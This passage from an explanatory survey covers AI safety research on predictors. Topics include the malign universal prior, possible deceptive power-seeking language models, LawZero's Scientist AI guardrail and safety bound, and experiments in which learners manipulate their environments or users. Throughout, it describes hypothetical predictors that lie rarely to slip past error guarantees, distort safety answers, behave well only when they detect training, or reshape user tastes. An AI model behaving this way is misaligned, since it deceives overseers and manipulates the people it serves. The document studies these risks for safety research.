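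Xu argues that such a program contains no extra instruction to misbehave, so the objection that applied in the warehouse does not apply here. The program describes a universe, and the inhabitants of that universe think of the plan to predict well and then deceive. The same argument applies to any learned agent whose misbehaviour would follow from its goal and what it knew.

Cole Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), came to take the argument more seriously for a different reason. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that its data come from a camera or a brain. The data could come from inside a star, so an honest program needs bits to specify an observer. The simulators would be interested only in decision-makers, so a program that described their universe would need fewer additional bits to specify the observer.

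Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. For it to be malign, the simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly early and have plenty of computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care about influencing other universes. They would also probably intervene at pivotal moments, and only a limited number of moments can be singled out with a short description. Each time one passed without an intervention, the predictor would assign less probability to the simulators.

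A more basic problem, which nostalgebraist raises in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that no program can calculate the Solomonoff prior, so simulated beings couldn't work out exactly what a predictor using it would do. They could study practical predictors instead, but those have to answer in a reasonable time, so they would favour fast programs. A program that simulates billions of years of history before making its first forecast would have almost no influence on these predictors.

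A commenter replied to the point about exact calculation by saying that manipulation doesn't require a perfect model. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will impress it without building a copy of the government. On speed, the commenter agreed that an induction method that made the best possible use of its computing power shouldn't have the problem, but said that the methods people build usually fall short of that.

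The choice of programming language matters too, since a universe that is simple to describe in one language may be complicated to describe in another. The usual defence of Solomonoff induction is that predictors using different languages come to agree as data accumulate. Another common defence is that real learners can use computable approximations to it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these two defences are in tension, because the approximations don't always come to agree.

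Solomonoff induction has a guaranteed limit on its total error over all time. One commenter on Wyeth's post thought that a version with limits on program length and running time would keep this guarantee and behave sensibly, but another replied that an agent could stay within the limit by lying rarely. Suppose the correct program is 1,000 bits long, which allows the predictor about 1,000 bits of avoidable error. Giving the true outcome a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds about 10 bits of error, so the guarantee would permit about 100 such lies. That is few for a predictor that makes millions of forecasts, but enough to do great harm.

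The story about simulated universes seems to matter very little for real learners, because a neural network does a limited amount of computation for each forecast and can't run the history of a universe. Wyeth wasn't sure whether the question was "purely academic". The more general worry is that a learner that considers a wide enough range of programs may come to rely on an agent that predicts well for its own reasons, and this doesn't depend on simulated universes.

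### What a language model might be

*Conditioning Predictive Models* lists nine things that a language model might be after pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict text. It describes these possibilities partly by the "camera" a model tracks, meaning the process that turns events in the world into the data the model predicts. For a language model, this process includes people writing text online and engineers collecting it.

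| What the model might be | Reason to expect it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| A loose collection of rules of thumb | Some versions remain plausible | Predicting people well should take some optimisation |
| A model of which words follow which | It fits the form of the training task | Good prediction requires knowledge of the world behind the text |
| A simulator of individual people | People wrote the text | What people write depends on their surroundings |
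| An agent pursuing a substitute, such as correct grammar | Plausible early in training | Substitutes eventually predict worse than real prediction |
| An agent minimising its training error | The goal is simple to represent | After training, it has to imagine what the training data would have been |
| An agent maximising long-run accuracy | The goal is almost as simple | Training doesn't reward sacrificing one forecast for later ones |
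| A deceptive agent seeking power | It can work out what training rewards without storing that as its goal | It needs long-term aims and knowledge of its own situation |
| A general inductor, which considers every possible source of its data | This may be the simplest way to represent the camera | It may conclude that simulators are producing its data |
| A model of the world with fixed, physical cameras | Accurate prediction requires a model of the world | It has to store a rule for which data sources count |

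The authors set aside the first four because they don't expect them to predict well enough at human level or above. The agent maximising long-run accuracy is most like Garrabrant's. It would choose a single policy for all its forecasts, and might give poor forecasts now to make later ones easier. The authors consider it mostly a special case of the deceptive agent.

They prefer the last possibility, and think it achievable mainly because prediction is a simple goal. A model that aimed to satisfy human preferences would need a complicated account of them. Deception could then be simpler, since the model could have some short goal of its own and work out what people wanted whenever it needed to. But any good predictor already contains a model of the world, so the goal "predict the next word" takes very little extra description, and a deceptive model that left it out would be hardly any simpler.

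The model also has to represent its camera, which weakens this argument, as the paper acknowledges. The paper raises the concern that "do whatever gains the most power" might be a compact way of deciding which data to predict in unfamiliar cases. It suggests collecting training data as straightforwardly as possible, to keep the honest description short. It also points out that a deceptive agent needs its own camera to track whether it is achieving its goal. The comparison therefore depends on which camera is simpler, which nobody has measured.

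The argument also covers only pre-training. Developers usually then train language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards responses for being helpful or completing a task. The resulting model may still be a predictor that predicts what a very helpful person would write. But it no longer has to predict everything, so training could discard the prediction and keep the planning machinery the model had used to predict people. The paper calls it plausible but uncertain that the model remains a predictor, though mixing in more pre-training should make this outcome more likely.

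### Can engineers leave agents out of the search?

In the exchange with Steven Byrnes about whether forecasts are decisions, Demski argued that no amount of true-or-false feedback can rule out an agent. Such feedback keeps hypotheses that predict well and discards the rest, and any sufficiently rich set of hypotheses will include some agents that predict well for as long as doing so serves their goals. More feedback of the same kind wouldn't help, as the two warehouse models show. They made the same forecasts on every record, so any score based on those forecasts had to be the same for both.

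Byrnes replied that the set doesn't need to be so rich, because the agency of an AI system can come from the system as a whole while its epistemic part is as limited as a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables with a table of probabilities for each one. In the warehouse, "time of day" might point to "people in the aisle", which points to "parcels collected". One entry in the tables might be a 70% chance of a crowd at noon. Learning changes the numbers in the tables, and no choice of numbers would make this three-variable net plan anything.

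Hubinger and colleagues' account of training supports this proposal in two ways. They note that a model that learns a separate answer for each input, like a simple lookup table, can never be an optimiser. They also think building a search into the rest of the system reduces the pressure for the model to develop its own. Byrnes's design has both features, with a simple world model and a separate planner.

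A Bayes net with a few hundred variables might be enough to model a warehouse, but not to predict a conversation or a war. Engineers could allow many more variables and let training determine how they connect. But if a variable can be any fixed function of the variables that point to it, a large enough net can carry out any computation a computer circuit can, including search. So using a Bayes net does little to rule out search unless its size and structure are also restricted.

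Demski's claim therefore seems right about rich model classes, though it doesn't follow that training is likely to pick an agent from one. Byrnes's way of avoiding the problem works if a limited class can support a highly capable system. The most capable AI systems of 2026 rely on large neural networks, which are a very rich class, so they don't yet show whether a limited class would be enough.

### Does good prediction require choices?

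Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives a reason to expect pressure towards agency even in systems that only answer questions. Learning well requires choosing what to observe and what to compute, and a system that makes those choices well will outperform one that doesn't make them. Demski and Garrabrant cite the essay to support their claim that powerful optimisers inside a system will have an incentive to be agents.

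*Conditioning Predictive Models* accepts part of this. A model that predicts tomorrow's posts on an internet forum can't simulate the whole world, so it has to decide which parts to model. The paper concludes that any competent predictor will be a mesa-optimiser to some degree. It suggests that engineers might still be able to give such a predictor the right goal, but acknowledges that the way the predictor manages its own resources raises additional alignment concerns.

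Suppose the warehouse's world model has a minute to improve a forecast with an expected squared error of 100. Running a detailed simulation of the crowd would lower the error by 30, and checking the delivery schedule would lower it by 5. If the model always picks the largest reduction, it will run the simulation. Now suppose it can also send the robot to look down the aisle, which would lower the error by 60, or close the gate to keep people out, which would lower it by 80. The same rule will then lead it to close the gate.

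Engineers can therefore get many of the benefits that Branwen describes by letting a predictor choose only which computations to run. Choosing observations is harder to confine, because a person or machine has to make them. A person could approve each request, as the mentor does in Cohen, Catt and Hutter's proposal for safer exploration, but this would be slow.

A predictor might also fail to respect the limit. *Conditioning Predictive Models* raises the concern that a model that is good at managing its own resources could come to treat the rest of the world as another resource for making predictions. This would be hard to test for, because a model that learned the wrong limit would behave normally until it had a chance to use resources beyond the correct one. The paper suggests that engineers would have to rely on the correct limit being the more natural one to learn, or on tools for examining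 the model's internals.

They raise a related problem about computation that stays inside the boundary. To make a hard forecast, a model might search through possible algorithms and run one that is itself an agent with a bad goal. A well-intentioned agent would try to avoid this, but "a prediction model doesn't care, it just outputs predictions". They suggest having the model reason in many small written steps, so that it can do difficult work without running such a search inside any single step. This helps only if the steps together become good enough to check for dangerous searches before any single step becomes powerful enough to run one.

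## The Scientist AI argument that a predictor can be trained without goals

Even if every rich class of models contains some agents, and no test is sure to find them, designers might still be able to set up training so that it doesn't favor agents. Scientist AI is a detailed attempt to do this. Its designers are the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio summarized the basic idea as "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety".

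In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (a system's means of affecting the world). They want to build a highly intelligent system while restricting its goals and affordances.

The central part of the system is a predictor. It receives a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that the statement is true. A scaffold of ordinary program code around the predictor selects the statements to give it and the answers to release. People can read this code, so they can see how the system makes its choices.

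### Why the 2025 proposal expected no agent

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept that a system that only answers questions can still affect the world through its users, and that a system aiming for long-run accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. They give several reasons to expect that Scientist AI would not try to make the world more predictable.

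Training takes place entirely inside a computer, on a fixed dataset, and changes only the predictor's parameters. Nothing that happens in the world during training can improve the score. Byrnes saw the same protection in learning from old text.

Each question should also have only one correct answer, given the data and the prior. If several answers scored equally well, a hidden agent could choose between them without lowering its score. This can happen when a question assumes something impossible. The probability of *y* given *x* is the probability of both divided by the probability of *x*, so if *x* has probability zero, the result is 0/0, which has no single correct value. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system reject such questions, along with those whose premises are extremely unlikely.

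Users can prevent self-fulfilling prophecies by asking the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. But if this premise contradicts the data, the conditional probability is again an undefined 0/0.

The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next. This is only partly reassuring, because the warehouse world model that preferred dim aisles needed no memory. Its rule was in its weights and applied every time the planner consulted it. A related problem, which Bengio and colleagues recognise, is that a hidden agent might work out its situation from the wording of a question. They suggest not mentioning the AI in questions where possible.

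Finally, the prior gives shorter theories a higher probability. Adding 10 bits of instructions for a hidden goal makes a theory 1,024 times less likely, and planning a takeover would use computing power needed for forecasts. This counts against the dim-aisle model, but much less against the simulated universes that Xu described, which need no such instructions. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research.

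### Separating claims from facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* presented the formal case a year later, beginning with the training data. A language model that learns to continue human text may pick up the goals and deceptions in it. Scientist AI would instead treat most text as evidence about the people who wrote it.

A step called contextualisation rewrites claims in the training text as records of who made them. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a record that this claim appeared on the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the results of running programs, and proven statements enter the data as plain facts.

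The data mostly show that somebody made a claim, but users want to know whether the claim is true. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might explain each record. If the record is that somebody claimed *x*, one of these statements must be "*x* is true". The predictor gives each statement a probability, and training adjusts those probabilities according to how well the statements explain the data.

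The argument assumes that facts will usually be the best explanation of the data. If a chemical is poisonous, that single fact can explain laboratory results, warning labels and news reports in many languages, and a theory that includes it can be shorter than one that explains each of them separately. But a popular misconception can also explain many remarks at once, so the predictor needs enough measurements to tell facts from misconceptions. The paper treats the assumption as something to test in a working system.

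Contextualisation makes the predictor less likely to copy human goals. The predictor could still learn to plan, because it has to explain what people who make plans say and do. Contextualisation is also unfinished. The paper lists what it must achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

### Training that ignores consequences

Training aims to make the predictor match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from starting with a broad prior over theories of the world and updating it on the dataset. The training loss is zero only if the predictor matches the posterior on every question. The paper calls such a predictor honest because only the prior and the data determine its answers, though those answers can still be wrong if the data are poor.

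With this target, the warehouse world model would no longer gain by steering the robot to the predictable aisle with a false report of 0 parcels in the crowded one. The posterior average for the crowded aisle is 10, so a report of 0 is off by 10 wherever the robot goes.

The paper also requires training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that no update, ranking or choice of model may depend on what the predictor's released answers cause. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then loses the game on purpose. Reinforcement learning on real outcomes would reward a predictor for making its predictions come true in this way, and so would a company that tested several saved versions of a predictor on real users and kept the one with the lowest error. Experiments have found that an outer loop of selection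 like this can expose an incentive to change the data.

The predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of its answers, and records of those consequences can go into a later model's dataset. One way to meet the requirement is to split the loss into two parts, one for explaining past data and one for forecasting the future. A stop-gradient between them keeps forecasting errors from changing the explanation of the past.

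The rule covers only a single training run. Over several generations of products, customers who dropped predictors whose forecasts turned out badly would also be selecting predictors by the consequences of their forecasts.

The formal definition uses symmetry. If two possible futures share the same past and are equally likely under the prior, training should treat a predictor the same as its counterpart with those futures swapped. The paper's example is a number that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast when that forecast is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in this range is accurate. A predictor could steer the number to +10 by forecasting 75% when it is below 10 and 25% when it is above. Swapping left and right would turn this into a predictor that steers to −10, so it lacks the required symmetry.

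The paper acknowledges that the symmetry doesn't exclude a predictor that always steers the number back towards 0, since its behaviour would be the same if positive and negative were swapped. This exception matters because such a predictor would also make the number easier to forecast, as Garrabrant's agent would want. The informal rule forbids training from rewarding that behaviour, but exactly how the informal rule relates to the formal one remains a question for future work.

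### Forecasts that change the outcome

When a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, the scaffold uses a more specific query, the probability of the outcome if the system publishes *q*. In the petrol website example, the correct answer is 0.2 + 0.6*q*. Each *q* has only one correct answer, so the predictor can't select among several. The scaffold then looks for a fixed point, where the correct answer equals *q*, and finds 50%.

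In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. The scaffold would choose among them by a written rule that people can check, such as picking the forecast with the lowest risk of harm. If that harm were a bank run, it would publish 10%. In the road example, where no forecast is correct, it could publish 50%, which has the smallest gap between forecast and outcome. Demski and Byrnes both wanted this kind of choice not to be left to chance, and here the designers make it openly.

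Before releasing an answer, the scaffold also runs a check called the guardrail. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and if it doesn't, then compares the two probabilities by their log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose the designers count a petrol shortage as a harm, and publishing the forecast would raise its probability from 20% to 50%. The log-odds would rise from −1.39 to 0. If the designers allow an increase of at most 1, the system withholds the forecast.

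The same predictor supplies both the forecast and the estimate of harm. A predictor with its own goal could therefore give a manipulative answer and also report that the answer was safe. The paper's main theorem is about how likely training is to produce such a predictor.

### The safety bound

A real predictor will never match the posterior exactly, so the theorem has to cover imperfect ones. The theorem defines a predictor as dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights, so it has some probability of producing a dangerous predictor.

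The proof sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share in any band. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The chance that the trained predictor is dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell in each band. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so it can't be higher than that.

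If one random predictor in a billion is dangerous at the worst level of loss, R_shell is 10⁻⁹. If training can make dangerous predictors 1,000 times more common (C_bad = 1,000), the bound is 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. If C_bad is 1/R_shell (here, a billion) or more, the bound is at least 1 and rules nothing out.

The theorem measures harm by the posterior's estimates, so it doesn't protect against a hazard that the data don't reveal. The paper also has to assume that the posterior would be safe to use with the guardrail. Answers that are each acceptable could together create an unacceptable risk. If each answer added 0.04 to the log-odds of a disaster, and these increases added up, 100 answers would raise a risk of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 180.

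With this assumption, a simpler argument shows that a predictor becomes safe as unlimited training brings it to the posterior. The bound is needed because real training stops earlier. How much the bound adds to the simpler argument depends on the sizes of R_shell and C_bad. The paper argues that both are small but doesn't prove it.

### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The argument for rarity applies to harms that require many coordinated errors, or very large ones. In the paper's example, the guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is serious damage to 100 healthy users. To cause this harm, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 conversational turns per user as safe, which is 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

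The paper offers this figure only as an illustration and says that the theorem doesn't assume errors are independent. But one would expect an agent's errors to have a common cause. The warehouse model that preferred dim aisles could give thousands of false estimates because of one rule. If one predictor in a million had a similar rule for the chatbot, and the rule worked, the share would be 10⁻⁶, however many errors the rule produced.

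An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, and every predictor in a band has the same total squared error. Ten of the questions matter for the harm, and a predictor is dangerous if at least 5% of its squared error falls on those ten. If the errors are equally likely to point in any direction, the average share on those ten is 1%, and the chance of reaching 5% is at most about one in a billion.

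This estimate depends on the errors having no preferred direction. According to the paper, it can fail if the harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, in which a predictor can change a lot with little effect on its loss. If errors on the ten questions barely affected the loss, 5% or more of a typical predictor's error might fall on them, and the estimate would give no protection.

To prevent this, the paper requires training to give substantial weight to questions about harm. That should help, but nobody can look up the correct answers, because the posterior is too hard to calculate exactly and the data don't include disasters that haven't happened. Training can therefore detect wrong answers only indirectly, for example when they conflict with the predictor's other answers.

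Measuring R_shell is also difficult. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors at a given level of loss, and finding many would refute the claim that they are rare. Finding none would be much weaker evidence, because researchers would need about three billion random samples without a dangerous one to be 95% confident that the share was below one in a billion. Random networks almost never predict well, so ordinary sampling would provide little data on the low-loss bands where trained predictors end up. The paper suggests using sampling methods from statistical physics to address this.

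### Could training make them common?

Consequence-invariance is the main reason to expect a small C_bad. If training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, it can favour dangerous predictors only if they happen to have some other feature that it rewards.

Internal search could be such a feature, since the earlier arguments about mesa-optimisers suggest that it can help a model predict a varied world. All predictors in the same band have the same loss, so accuracy alone can't favour the ones that search, but training might reach that loss most easily by finding a predictor that searches. Suppose R_shell is one in a billion in this band, all the dangerous predictors search, and training nearly always produces a predictor that searches.

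| Random predictors that search | Searching predictors that are dangerous | Increase due to training | Dangerous share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 times | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million times | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 | 100 million times | 1 in 10 |

Training doesn't reward danger in any of these cases. The outcome depends entirely on what share of the searching predictors are dangerous, which could be high even if dangerous predictors are rare among random networks. Most searches might be harmless, since a predictor can search for explanations without choosing its answers for their effects. Searching predictors may also be hard to reach by training in small steps, which would reduce the effect.

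The paper proposes comparing many predictors with the same loss to see whether features visible to training, such as gradient size, predict which ones show behavior used as a proxy for danger. If they do, C_bad may be large.

Consequence-invariance alone doesn't guarantee a predictor without goals. Training the warehouse world model on old records satisfied the informal rule, yet the honest model and the dim-aisle model had the same training error. Scientist AI's ideal loss would distinguish them, because the dim-aisle model's predictions differ from the posterior once the planner is connected. Whether a practical loss would also distinguish them depends on how well training covers such cases.

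### Inner optimisers and hidden knowledge

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* considers the objection that an inner optimiser might develop a goal that training never rewarded. It replies that lasting harm requires a coordinated pattern of errors, and that the bound covers any such pattern, whether the errors come from an inner optimiser or from ordinary inaccuracy. This reading of the theorem is correct, because the theorem counts dangerous predictors of every kind. But an inner optimiser is also the most plausible single cause of many coordinated errors, so the possibility of one makes it harder to believe that R_shell is tiny.

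The reply also barely addresses the case of an agent that needs only one well-placed lie. The theorem allows the designers to name any harm, but the argument for rarity is weaker when a single answer could cause that harm, because one false estimate may add almost nothing to a loss averaged over a huge number of questions.

A further problem is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to output what it has inferred internally. The Explainer helps by writing out intermediate reasoning as explicit statements. The predictor assigns a probability to each one, and the final answer depends on them, so training penalises an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion. If a model reasoned about an agent's plans, the plans should appear in some of these explanations.

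The paper concedes that this is only a partial solution. Some knowledge inside the network might not be expressible in words, and an inner optimiser might produce coherent explanations while still distorting answers about safety. The paper replies that the distortions would have to form a coordinated pattern, so the argument returns to R_shell and C_bad.

*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) makes the more limited claim that the system won't lie, though it may withhold knowledge. This could be enough for a cautious guardrail. If the predictor has learned that an action is dangerous but reports only uncertainty, a guardrail that requires confidence in safety will still block the action. The formal result behind the claim assumes that training brings the predictor close to the posterior on the questions it will receive. It then shows that unjustified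 confidence becomes rare on those questions, but a single rare case could be enough for an agent waiting for an opportunity.

### Agents built on the predictor

The theorem doesn't cover agents that use the predictor, which is a large gap because many users want systems that act. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio believes that further research has shown how to turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees.

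Such an agent needs its own safety argument because of the problem of relative scale, in which a planner that tries a million actions may find the few that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that asking the system for action plans could bring back the risks of agents. The 2026 paper also leaves out deliberate misuse, questions designed to trick the predictor, and interactions between several predictors.

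### Criticism and experiments

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI, and that the method has practical and theoretical weaknesses. It also questions whether an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. This last objection applies less to the 2026 design than to the 2025 one, because the 2026 predictor is supposed to forecast the effects of its own answers.

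Wiblin also reports criticisms that the approach might not be so technically sound in practice and that it might arrive too late to matter. The design makes a late arrival more likely because it rules out the cheapest starting point, an existing language model, which might already have absorbed human goals. LawZero (2026) announced in July that it will use computing resources donated by the chipmaker Nvidia to train and evaluate the main components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

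LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the paper as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee", and says the paper proposes experiments to test those assumptions. A first step could be to fine-tune an ordinary language model on contextualised data and compare its honesty with the original model's. The paper suggests this comparison as a source of evidence, even though the final design would not start from an ordinary language model.

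In an experimental study on LawZero's research page, researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read a particular sentence. They either switched off some of the activity, as in a training technique called dropout, or added random noise. The models could identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two disturbances apart. The study doesn't estimate R_shell or C_bad, but the researchers discuss whether a model might use such signals to recognise that it is being trained. A deceptive predictor could use that knowledge to decide when to behave well.

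## Experiments in which a learner can improve its predictions by changing the world

The Scientist AI design requires that training never reward a predictor for what its answers cause. Researchers can use very small learners to check whether common training methods already meet this requirement. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built two tests in which a learner can raise its score either by doing its task well or by changing the data it will see next, which they call auto-induced distributional shift. An incentive to cause this shift is hidden if the learner would behave as though the incentive weren't there, even with unlimited capacity and training, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it.

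### A forecast that makes the next one easier

In the first test, the learner has no inputs and predicts two numbers at each step. The second number always comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The first number is exactly 0 if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for the second number one step earlier. Otherwise, it has mean 0 and variance σ². The score is squared error, so the best honest prediction for both numbers is always 0.

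A learner that predicts just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.5² = 0.25 to its expected error now and removes σ² from its error at the next step. If both steps count equally, this lowers its total expected error whenever σ² is above 0.25. With σ² = 1, an honest learner has an expected error of 2 per step, and one that always predicts just over 0.5 has an expected error of 1.25. This is a two-step version of Garrabrant's takeover, in which the learner makes a slightly distorted prediction now and the world becomes more predictable afterwards.

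Ordinary gradient descent almost never made this trade. It moves each prediction towards the number that arrived, and those numbers average 0, so the prediction stays near 0. The benefit appears one step later, in the error for a different number, and the calculation doesn't connect that error with the earlier prediction. Even a gradient that passed through the environment would miss the benefit, because the variance changes only when the prediction crosses 0.5, so a small change to a prediction near 0 has no effect on it.

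The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a method for tuning a network's settings while it learns. Many learners train side by side, each in its own copy of the environment. Every few steps, an outer loop ranks them by their latest error, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts the learning rates. Each learner still uses gradient descent, but the outer loop tends to copy those whose predictions have drifted above 0.5, because they have an easier number to predict and so tend to have lower error.

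Large populations with frequent copying often failed the test. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that has drifted far enough, and frequent copying gives the outer loop more chances to spread it. The researchers measured how high the predictions went, so there is no failure rate to report. The error measure was the same with and without the outer loop. An engineer who added population-based training only to find a better learning rate could get a manipulative predictor without changing the predictor's purpose.

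### Cooperating with a past self

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the agent to count only its current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation is a failure because it means the agent is acting on future rewards it was supposed to ignore.

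Agents without an outer loop almost always passed. With population-based training as the outer loop, they often failed by cooperating, even when the outer loop ran after every move and so had a time horizon no longer than the agents' own. Krueger and colleagues suspected two causes and designed a control experiment for each.

The first suspected cause of the cooperation was optimising reward over more than one move. To test this, one experiment replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the total reward over several moves. Agents again cooperated, but only when the outer loop's interval was longer than one move.

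The second was correlation between the agent's successive moves. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of the reward for each action. If the agent's previous moves were evenly mixed, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, so the agent would defect. But if the agent usually repeats its previous move, it mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0. Its estimate for cooperation can then equal or exceed its estimate for defection. With no outer loop and no weight on future rewards, 10 out of 30 Q-learning agents came to cooperate most of the time, and the pattern persisted when the runs were extended from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

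The researchers got this result by giving each agent an artificial memory of a bad outcome from defecting and starting it in the state that follows cooperation. Without that setup, every agent learned to defect. The result still weakens the case for relying on short horizons, because a learner that counts only immediate rewards can behave as if it looked ahead when its data don't separate what an action causes from what usually accompanies it.

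### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. It moves the learners between copies of the environment so that none stays to benefit from its own manipulation. Suppose two learners in the first test swap places at every step, with σ² = 1. One is honest and the other, the manipulator, always predicts just over 0.5. The manipulator always arrives where the honest learner has just been, so its expected error is 2.25. The honest learner arrives where the manipulator has just been and has an expected error of 1, so the outer loop now copies the honest learner. Demski explains in the same way why manipulative hypotheses lose inside a single predictor.

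Context swapping reduced manipulation in both tests to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and no Q-learning agent became a habitual cooperator. The main exception was in small populations with very frequent copying. With ten learners and copying after every move, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy failed in a more complicated simulation of a news recommendation website. The site has ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article each visitor will click and uses its predictions to choose what to put at the top. Seeing an article there makes that type of user more interested in similar ones, and users are more likely to return if they like what they see. The network can therefore become more accurate by learning people's tastes, by changing those tastes, or by driving away users who are hard to predict.

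The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, each with 20 learners. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the site.

A more accurate recommender might change its users more just because it shows them what they like, so the researchers also compared the two methods at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training above about 60% accuracy, and less below it. They concluded that only fairly strong learners can detect the incentive. The simulation makes users change under any training method, so it can show only that the outer loop adds to the change. The pattern also held only when the users started out evenly mixed and the mix of users could change faster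 than their interests.

Here context swapping made little difference to how much users changed under population-based training, and without that training it hampered learning. The researchers think this is because the copies of the site become different from one another, so the best predictions for one are wrong for another. Context swapping needs interchangeable environments, but a learner with a lot of influence makes its environment less like the others.

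### Influence on real users

Predictions can influence people's behavior even if the predictor doesn't learn to exploit that influence. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people played five rounds of a game based on Newcomb's paradox, where a player chooses one box or two after a predictor has guessed which. The AI always predicted one box for one group and two boxes for the other, but the players didn't know this. The groups' choices diverged in a pattern consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. Someone tracking only the AI's accuracy could have mistaken the change in the players' choices for learning by the AI.

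Real recommenders also limit what they can learn. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), based on a field experiment, describes a system that rarely shows a user some category of content and so gets little evidence about whether the user would like it. A temporary campaign that shows the user that category can change their feed long after the campaign ends, because the system learns from the user's responses. The rarely shown category is like the warehouse aisle that the robot never visits. The system need not have gained anything from misjudging the user's taste.

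Users may be able to protect themselves from unwanted shifts in opinion by consuming less content. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who do this because they know that recommendations affect them. In the model, consuming less can prevent or limit the shifts while people still get some benefit from the site. It would work the same way whether or not the recommender had an incentive to cause the shifts.

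### Agents rewarded for avoiding surprise

Unlike Krueger and colleagues' tests, *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) explicitly gave agents the goal of making the world predictable, to see how they would behave. Its results are therefore evidence about what a system with this goal would do, not about whether training for accuracy would produce one.

The agent fits a simple probability model to the states it has seen in the current episode. Its reward for each new state is the logarithm of the probability the model gave that state. In Tetris, the model records how often each square of the board has been full. If a square has been empty 90% of the time, finding it empty again earns ln 0.9 = −0.11, and finding it full earns ln 0.1 = −2.30. The reward for the whole board is the sum of the rewards for its 40 squares. Like Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, this agent can raise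 its score only by acting.

After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played a small version of Tetris without losing, matching an agent rewarded for not losing. Clearing rows keeps the board familiar, because uncleared pieces pile up in new patterns. In the shooting game Doom, the agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it, and it fell less often.

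Berseth and colleagues also estimated the entropy of the states that different agents visited. Lower entropy means the states are more predictable, and entropy can be negative for continuous quantities.

| Game | Novelty-seeking agent | Random agent | Surprise-avoiding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 18.6 | 17.1 | 5.2 |
| Doom, Take Cover | −4.7 | −5.9 | −13.2 |
| Doom, Defend the Line | 19.6 | 19.9 | −23.4 |
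| River Raid | 264.4 | 269.1 | 274.9 |

In River Raid, an Atari game, the agent did slightly worse than chance at its own goal. For their main experiments, Berseth and colleagues chose unstable environments where an agent that does nothing runs into trouble. In a quiet environment, an agent with this goal might just stay where it was.

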